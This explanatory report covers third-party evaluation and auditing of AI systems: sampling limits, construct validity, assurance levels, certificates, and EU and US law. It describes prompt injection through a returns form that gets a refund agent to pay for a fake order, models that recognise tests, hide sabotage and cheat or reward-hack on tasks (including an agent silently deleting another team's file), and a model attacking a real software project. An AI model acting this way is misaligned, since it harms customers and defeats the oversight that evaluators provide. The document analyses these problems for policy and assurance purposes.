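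A success rate just below 1% may still be too high. If thieves made 2,000 attempts in a year, nearly 20 could succeed, even though the tester's clean result was correct.

The calculation also covers only attacks like the ones the tester tried. To get a random sample of attacks, the tester would need a list of everything an attacker might do, and nobody has one. If all 300 attempts were variations on a fake order number, the tester has learned almost nothing about instructions hidden in a returns form. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against testers who adapt their attacks to the defence. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found models' protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

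A confirmed attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but the system may still be vulnerable after any number of failed attempts. A statement that testers "found no vulnerabilities" therefore means little without the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and the testers' skill. The statement would mean more if, for example, the testers had spent a month on the system and had found serious flaws in similar products.

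### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An exam on the history of locks does not measure skill at picking them, even if people who are good at picking locks tend to score well. Similarly, a model may answer questions about hacking correctly but be unable to hack anything. A test has external validity if its results hold in real use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show both external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

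Automated grading can weaken construct validity, because evaluators may end up measuring whatever software can easily mark. Checking whether an agent misled a customer about the right to a refund is much harder than checking whether it paid one, so a test suite may cover payments thoroughly and ignore misleading statements. The network also recommends comparing models with people or with other AI systems. A score of 10% might be poor on an easy test but alarming on one that experts usually fail.

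Public tests are also prone to contamination. A model trained on the questions or their format may score higher than it would on new ones. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, and safer than it is in a safeguard test, where the developer may have trained it to refuse those exact requests. Private questions, such as DualChem's, reduce this risk.

An agent can also find the answers while it is taking the test. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the testers did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the situation they are imitating. One of NIST's examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. If an agent copies a published fix instead of working one out, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

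Weak elicitation usually understates a model's abilities, so a dangerous model can get a low score. A capability score is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is harder to assume now that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test for unintended goals) in 96% of cases.

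Suppose a model sabotages 5% of the tasks it doesn't classify as tests, and none of the others. If it classifies 96% of test tasks as tests, the testers will see sabotage in only 0.2% of tasks. If it never classifies ordinary tasks as tests, it will sabotage 5% of customers' tasks, 25 times the rate seen in testing.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can suspect a test and carry on as usual, and one that suspected a test in every conversation could not keep its bad behaviour for real customers. Testers need to know both how often a model says it may be in a test and how well it can tell tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both in four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had each model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for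 attempts to sabotage safety research.

Counting only the times a model writes that it may be in a test can underestimate how often it suspects one. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of being evaluated was significant and "not always verbalized".

A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on its good behaviour than on its bad behaviour. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the episode in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend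 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing out that the model thought nobody would get hurt.

The retailer's tester can at least avoid obvious clues. A customer called "Test User 7" who orders 1,000 identical kettles is more likely to seem suspicious than one with an ordinary name, a plausible order and one or two spelling mistakes.

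### Results with a short life

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct result can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models, customers change the software around them and people start using them differently. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. For the retailer's agent, a finding might hold only for one version of the model, one set of instructions and a refund limit of £100.

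Some changes matter even though they don't affect the attack success rate. If the retailer raises the refund limit to £1,000, the rate may stay at 2%, but each success can cost ten times as much.

Testing everything again after each change would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest thorough reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. A result can go out of date even if the product stays the same, because somebody may discover a new attack after the test.

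### Ranking products by Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. News reports focused on one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. The tracker is partly meant to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

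Gray Swan defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This is easy to misread as the share of scenarios in which it cheated. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but that would be a fifth of one scenario. A model would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. The model that cheated in only one scenario might suit a company that never gives it that kind of task. Readers can partly check for such patterns, because Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments in which the scenarios take place.

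Chance also affects the models' ranking. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and its margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rate for Gemini 4 Neon is also uncertain, so the retailer should not give much weight to the gap between the two, but both differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash by far too much for the difference to be due to chance.

A buyer also needs to know what counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, which some people would call carelessness, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It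 uses another model to find the cases and treats its figures as minimums because that model can miss some. A 5% rate from AISI and a 5% rate from Gray Swan could therefore describe quite different behaviour.

The wording of the instructions can change the rate too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, compares different prompts for the same task. Cheating occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. The retailer writes its own instructions, so its agent could cheat more or less often than the same model did in Gray Swan's tests. The retailer also can't safely assume that asking the agent not to cheat will help.

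The ranking also depends on which danger the buyer cares about. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the most resistant to hidden instructions. For a retailer worried that a thief might hide instructions in a returns form, that resistance matters more than the cheating results that made the headlines.

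Models from the same developer can have very different test results, so the developer's name is a poor substitute for the exact version. Google's Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, more than three times that of Opus 5.5. If the retailer's supplier promises only "the latest Claude" or "a Gemini model", the retailer cannot tell which result applies.

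Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder's link to OpenAI's board is another possible conflict, since an OpenAI model ranked first. Nvidia's models were among the worst for cheating even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan develop 12 more benchmarks, which is some evidence against favouritism. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the tests to check for bias.

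## Certificates, standards and assurance levels

An AI vendor is more likely to send a buyer certificates than attack success rates. A certificate states that somebody checked something against a written standard, so its value depends on what they checked. Buyers need to tell four kinds of document apart.

| Document | Issued by | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company has an organised system for managing information security (27001) or AI (42001) | Whether any particular product resists attack |
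| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The company's controls suit their purpose and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a stated period | Whether those controls would stop an attack on an AI agent |
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | An accreditation body | A laboratory can carry out certain named tests competently and impartially | Whether any product passed |
| Product certificate from a body that follows ISO/IEC 17065 | A certification body | A product met a list of requirements | Dangers that the list omits |

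ISO, the international standards organisation, does not issue certificates itself. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, so a supplier could have one for its head office but not for the team that runs its agent. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It requires a policy, named people in charge, risk assessments and regular reviews. Certificates under both standards normally last three years, with annual checks.

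The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked, usually over several months. The most informative part of a Type 2 report is its list of tests and any exceptions the auditor found, which a buyer doesn't see in a brochure that says only "SOC 2 compliant".

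The other two standards apply to the organisations that do the checking, so a brochure that calls a product "ISO 17025 certified" is wrong. A laboratory's accreditation covers only the tests on its official list, so a laboratory accredited to test encryption may know nothing about hidden instructions.

The main difference is whether an assessment examines how a company works or what its product does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should cover both, because each gives useful but incomplete signals. Its method uses interviews to examine the process, and data, models and test results to examine the outcomes. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. They did not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, which would take long studies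 in several industries. A buyer who treats a management certificate as evidence of a secure product is relying on that unproven link.

### A certified company with a vulnerable agent

Suppose the retailer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report. The certification auditor read the retailer's AI policy, met the manager in charge of the agent and saw a risk register that listed "manipulation by customers". The SOC 2 auditor picked 25 former employees and confirmed that each had lost access to the retailer's systems within a day of leaving. The same auditor found that a manager had approved every software change in a sample.

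A tester then hides an instruction in a returns form, and the agent refunds £100 for an order that never existed. None of the controls the auditors examined has failed. The agent used its own valid login, stayed within its refund limit and recorded the payment. Access controls block actions that people have no permission to take, but the tester got the agent to misuse a permission it had.

ISO/IEC 42001 does require the retailer to assess its AI risks, and a demanding auditor might have asked whether anyone had tried to manipulate the agent. But the retailer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

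Developers' certificates have the same limit. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and 18 months later its model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. The certificate was not meant to predict such behavior.

These documents are still worth having. A supplier that forgets to remove former employees' access would probably also be slow to respond to a hijacked agent. A stolen password can also expose every address in the database.

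A product certificate would come closer to what the retailer wants, but it suits products that stay the same. A kettle made next month will closely resemble the one the laboratory tested, whereas the retailer rewrites its agent's instructions every week and the developer may replace the underlying model. The certifier would have to decide which changes invalidate the certificate, and Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on this.

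### Four levels of assurance

An audit can also state how much confidence it justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Access | Duration | What it can detect | What it must assume | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
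| 2: moderate | Gray-box access to important systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, and interviews in several departments | Months at least | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
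| 3: high | White-box access to all models, plus any relevant record, decision or employee | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size |
| 4: very high | Full access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

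An assurance level measures how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's protections are very poor.

The higher levels are mainly meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are correct for what it examined but wrong for the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might find that a developer's best-known product has excellent safeguards, while the developer's staff use a more capable model with far fewer. Or the developer might protect its public service well but store the weights on a poorly guarded server, from which a thief could take the model without any of its safeguards.

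Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. Even level 1 would not be worth the cost for the retailer, which would lose about £4,000 a year in refunds if thieves made 2,000 attempts and 2% succeeded. But a developer can spread the cost of one audit of its model over thousands of customers.

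In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and thought level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought that large investments might make level 3 feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. The hardest task is to show that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a memory stick, and an auditor would have to rule out both. Possible remedies include rewards for whistleblowers and cryptographic proof of how a company used its computers.

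The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It leaves open which later systems would need the higher levels.

### Whether the embedded evaluations reach level 2

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to level 2. Its embedded staff have broad access to internal tools. The arrangement was only about two months old in early December 2026 and was continuing. METR's first report after it began was mainly about how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a full level 2 audit, the auditors would also reproduce a sample of the company's tests, attack its safeguards thoroughly and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using.

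The projects at OpenAI meet some of the conditions. Apollo Research has four months, which is long enough, but its staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Level 2 calls for interviews in safety, security, policy and product teams, so whether Apollo can meet that requirement depends largely on which employees OpenAI has approved. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests, which is typical of level 2, but its project lasts six weeks, which is typical of level 1.

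None of these projects fully meets the definition of level 2, because it requires accredited evaluators and the field has no established accreditation scheme. Without that condition, METR's work at Anthropic probably reaches level 2 for the risks it covers, while the OpenAI projects fall between levels 1 and 2. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper that defines the levels, so someone else should do the official grading.

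### Who checks the checkers

In established industries, accreditation bodies check the organisations that issue certificates and run tests. In Britain, assessors from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service review a certifier's procedures and watch its auditors at work. Similar bodies abroad review the accreditation service in turn. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what a certifier needs to know and do before it certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

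Accreditation works best when competent testers agree on a method. An assessor can give two laboratories the same steel bar and check whether they measure the same strength. But a red team's results depend on its inventiveness, so an assessor who insisted on identical results might exclude the better team.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting people as well as organisations. Auditors would earn a basic qualification and then add specialities such as biosecurity or information security. Researchers without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would keep a small field from shrinking further.

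They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay more than a government does. To make it harder for one government or the AI industry to control the body, several governments would appoint its board members, and many of them would come from outside AI and auditing.

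One of its methods would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In Gujarat, repeat readings were essential to the reform that made pollution auditors more truthful. Repeating a frontier audit would be far more expensive, and the developer would have to reveal its secrets to another organisation, but even occasional repeats would give auditors a reason to be careful. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists pay for public studies of audit quality, including whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

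Britain has started more cautiously. In September 2025 the government published a plan for third-party AI assurance that began with the profession, through a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assurers need and guidance on the information they should receive. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Defining the skills first makes sense because an accreditation body cannot assess them otherwise. However, a voluntary code will do little about assurers who ignore it.

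### Certificates linked to insurance

The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and related matters. An independent auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack its agent at least every three months. A certificate can help the company get insurance against losses the agent causes.

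This certificate is much more relevant to the retailer than a SOC 2 report, because it requires someone to try to manipulate the agent. The agent changes weekly, though, so quarterly tests would miss most changes. The retailer should also ask for the results behind the certificate, since an agent that pays 2% of false refund claims might be acceptable with a £100 refund limit but not with a £10,000 one.

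The AI Underwriting Company has competing incentives in setting its standard. It would lose money or customers if agents with its certificate caused many insured losses, which favors a strict standard, but it also benefits when more companies want the certificate, which favors one that is easy to meet. The incentive to be strict should outweigh the other once insurers have paid enough claims to compare certified agents with others, but a young market has few claims.

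Brundage and colleagues, who include two of the company's employees, ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. A business that does not know whether its policy covers AI losses has less reason to pay more for an audited product.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the accompanying code of practice also requires evaluation by qualified independent outsiders. The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already undergone it. A developer can also skip it if an early search, such as advertising for 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator, but must then account for the extra uncertainty when assessing the risk. While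 evaluators are scarce, developers could use the second exception often.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the British and American institutes, the Commission therefore does not depend on a developer's goodwill for access.

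*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports interest in mandatory audits in California, where lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The state's current law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

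Illinois is the only state so far to require audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers must have an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety check their compliance every year from January 2028. The auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

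*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audits confirm whether companies follow their own standards. This makes them more like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than a security test. A developer can pass by promising to run three weak tests and then running them. The state may also struggle to find out what a developer has redacted. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report, although developers must keep it for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterward.

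The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay about as much as a level 2 audit would have cost, though the damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

Massachusetts may go further. A provision that its Senate passed in July would require developers of the most powerful models to hire outsiders to check the models for catastrophic risks, every four months according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. These checks would test the models, not just whether a company keeps its promises. The House version of the bill does not include this provision. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December and that the bill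 will die if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

### The dispute over licensing evaluators

Congress could override all these state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do so and impose a duty of care on AI companies. But the dispute over evaluators is mostly about the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House and a separate draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

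The FRONTIER Act would create a new official in the Commerce Department to license "independent verification organisations". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties. All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a yearly compliance audit. Large developers that have revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the licensing rules would have to cover conflicts of interest, funding and the loss of a licence. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. The bill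 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent testing and let the government block dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would still require outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

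Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company's draft bill did not include everything it wanted in law. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

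Bullock's prediction fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors sold cheap, lenient reports. But those auditors already had licences the regulator could withdraw, so licensing improves behaviour only if somebody checks the work and bad auditors lose their licences. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act because the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The new official would first have to find such failures, preferably by paying for repeat evaluations.

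Licensing also gives the government influence over evaluators. The Commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants licences, and a verifier that criticised a company the government favours might fear losing its licence. Under the Act, Congress's audit office would report every year on verifiers' independence from the AI industry, but not from the government. Anthropic's draft would give the government less power to punish evaluators for honest findings, but also no way to remove an incompetent evaluator.

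Licensing verifiers would not stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, because developers would still choose among the licensed verifiers. The standard leaves plenty of room for leniency, since verifiers would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the benefits of a new model, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

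## Whether evaluation should be public, private or mixed

The debate over whether the state should test AI systems is about frontier models that might help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, not everyday products such as a retailer's refund agent. A bad test of a frontier model could harm people who never chose to use it. Some people want the state to test these models itself, while others would leave the work to private organisations, with or without a public body to supervise them.

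### The case for state evaluation

Supporters of state evaluation first point out that governments have secret intelligence that private testers usually lack. Developers partly agree. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, thinks outside testing may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where companies may lack the data or expertise.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. It found that public bodies did more of the auditing when outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues therefore want public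 bodies to take part directly when tests for critical dangers require gray-box or white-box access. However, they compared who does the auditing without assessing how well it works, so the pattern may partly reflect history or politics.

Critics reply that secret intelligence is useless without skilled testers, whom governments struggle to hire. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body auditing frontier AI in the United States could need hundreds of staff. They scaled other regulators' workforces to the size of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on cybersecurity regulation at nuclear power plants. They call these figures rough, and the industry has grown since. But even a few hundred staff would roughly match the number of people Brundage and colleagues counted in the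 whole field in January 2026.

The British institute, AISI, shows that a government can hire such people. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that it succeeded because it had early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. The American centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 50 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing, so it is weak partly because the government chose to give it so little money. AISI also published its warning about Claude Mythos within a week, although governments can be slow. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts whom a public body can appoint quickly when demand suddenly rises.

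Supporters also argue that a public body doesn't depend on client fees and so has no client to please, although it still has to please politicians. According to a senator's letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department's new scientific integrity policy, issued on 19 August, dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, and a provision for independent review of methods. COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions* (2026), which 20 organisations signed, asks the department to restore its ban on political interference and its explicit protection for whistleblowers. The complaints are mostly about census and economic statistics, but Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, points out that the department also oversees NIST, and therefore the American testing centre.

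A government could answer this objection by giving its evaluators legal protection, though that may be harder in the United States than elsewhere. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode federal agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. The EU has instead brought in outsiders, appointing 60 independent experts in June 2026 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). Officials have less control over outside experts than over employees, but they can still choose experts who are likely to agree with them.

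The last argument for public evaluation is that decisions about public danger need public authority. Voters can remove a government that approves a dangerous model, but not the head of a testing firm. One objection is that the state can make the decision without doing the tests, just as a court can convict someone on evidence from an outside laboratory. But in court the defence can bring its own expert, while a minister with a single confidential report on an unreleased model may have nobody to ask for a second opinion unless the government employs some testers itself.

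Secrecy is a more serious problem for this part of the argument, because voters can't judge decisions they know nothing about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about the unpublished White House framework from people with different political views. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, so that people could see and question its work. Some developers of open models, which the framework leaves out, feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

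The American centre was reportedly ordered to stop publishing capability reports. This is evidence against how one government evaluates AI more than against state evaluation in general, because a government can publish scores without revealing its test questions.

### The case for private evaluation

Brundage and colleagues argue that expertise and speed are mostly in the private sector. They say most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise, adapt to new kinds of model and match the pace of private innovation. Private testers who work with several developers can also spread good practices among them.

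The trouble with this argument is that most of the private sector's experts work for developers, and nobody wants developers to test themselves. The largest specialist evaluator, AISI, is a public body. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panelists at its February 2026 workshop said companies' demand for independent testing was still too weak and investors were hesitant. Supporters can answer that laws requiring audits would create the demand, and that firms could then grow faster than a government department. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about an industry that is still very small.

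Brundage and colleagues also want to spread power. Governments will already be regulating AI, enforcing the rules and making national security policy. If governments did most of the testing too, a single mistake or corrupt official could affect everything. Private organisations have different incentives and tend to fail in different ways.

But having many testers doesn't spread power very far if they depend financially on the same few developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small testers may. According to Stan, METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR could have paid from its donations, but a smaller evaluator might have had to accept the credits or abandon the investigation. METR also used a model from the same family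 as one that took part in the attack, and if such models tend to overlook each other's misconduct, the investigation could have missed something.

Supporters of private evaluation often add that competition improves testing. Fathom expects a "race to the top" among verifiers. This would work if developers' customers could see who tests best, but reports are often confidential, so a developer can choose a lenient tester without its customers noticing.

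Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its policy framework. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators be randomly assigned to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It would also leave evaluators mostly free to publish anything that isn't confidential. These remedies are sensible, but they need a public body to rate evaluators and enforce the results, so they amount to a mixed system.

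### Private testers under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues also consider a purely private system inadequate and want private organisations to do most of the testing under rules that governments set and enforce. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the aim as keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

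*Regulatory Markets* (2023) sets out the theory behind many of these proposals. The government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which choose their own methods. For example, the government could require banks to offer credit to a certain share of customers. To keep its licence, a private regulator must show that it achieves the required outcomes. Lenient regulators should therefore lose their licences, however popular they are with the companies they oversee.

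This works best when the government can measure the outcome, as it can with the number of loans made each year. But there may be no biological attacks involving AI for a decade, whether the verifiers are strict or careless, and withdrawing a verifier's licence after an attack would be too late to prevent the harm. For rare catastrophes, the supervisor therefore has to judge how good the testing is.

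The main objection is that public bodies delegate because they lack expertise, but they need that same expertise to supervise. Boeing's regulator had a similar problem when it relied on the company's own engineers. Supporters can reply that checking a test takes fewer people than running one. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies that oversee private auditors usually have fewer staff, with more general skills. The American body responsible for radio devices, for example, had fewer than 30 people doing this oversight.

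The reply is weaker for AI than for radios, because a supervisor can check a radio test against a settled standard. Stein and colleagues would let developers choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. They note that in aviation and several other industries, public bodies first learned from their access to companies, then wrote standard guidelines, and only later handed over more of the auditing. Anthropic proposes nearly the opposite order, starting with private evaluators and building up a government function that might eventually replace them. The order in aviation seems safer for the most dangerous tests, since officials who have never done such a test will struggle to recognise a bad one.

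The industry might also capture the supervisor. AI companies have far more money than any likely supervisor and could hire its best staff. They could buy the testers too. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of licensed private regulators, examines whether start-ups in this market could avoid that. The risk would be greatest if the industry supervised itself. Lawfare discusses a model based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms govern themselves under rules that the government approves. An AI version could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, which every major American developer except xAI has joined. It would have the expertise, but its members would be the companies under examination.

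Capture can also happen while the rules are being written. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

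There are two main proposals for limiting the industry's influence. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. However, the industry would have an incentive to gain control of a clearinghouse, and insurers have little financial reason to prevent catastrophes that their policies exclude.

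California has chosen a mixed system. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed one law that creates a framework for independent verification organisations and another that sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state has until January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations.

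### A government that tests the AI it uses

All three positions treat the government as a protector of the public, but it is also a large customer of AI companies. In August 2025 the American government arranged for its agencies to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and officials now use such models to research policies and draft memos. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that nobody in the executive branch has much reason to check whether a model favours it.

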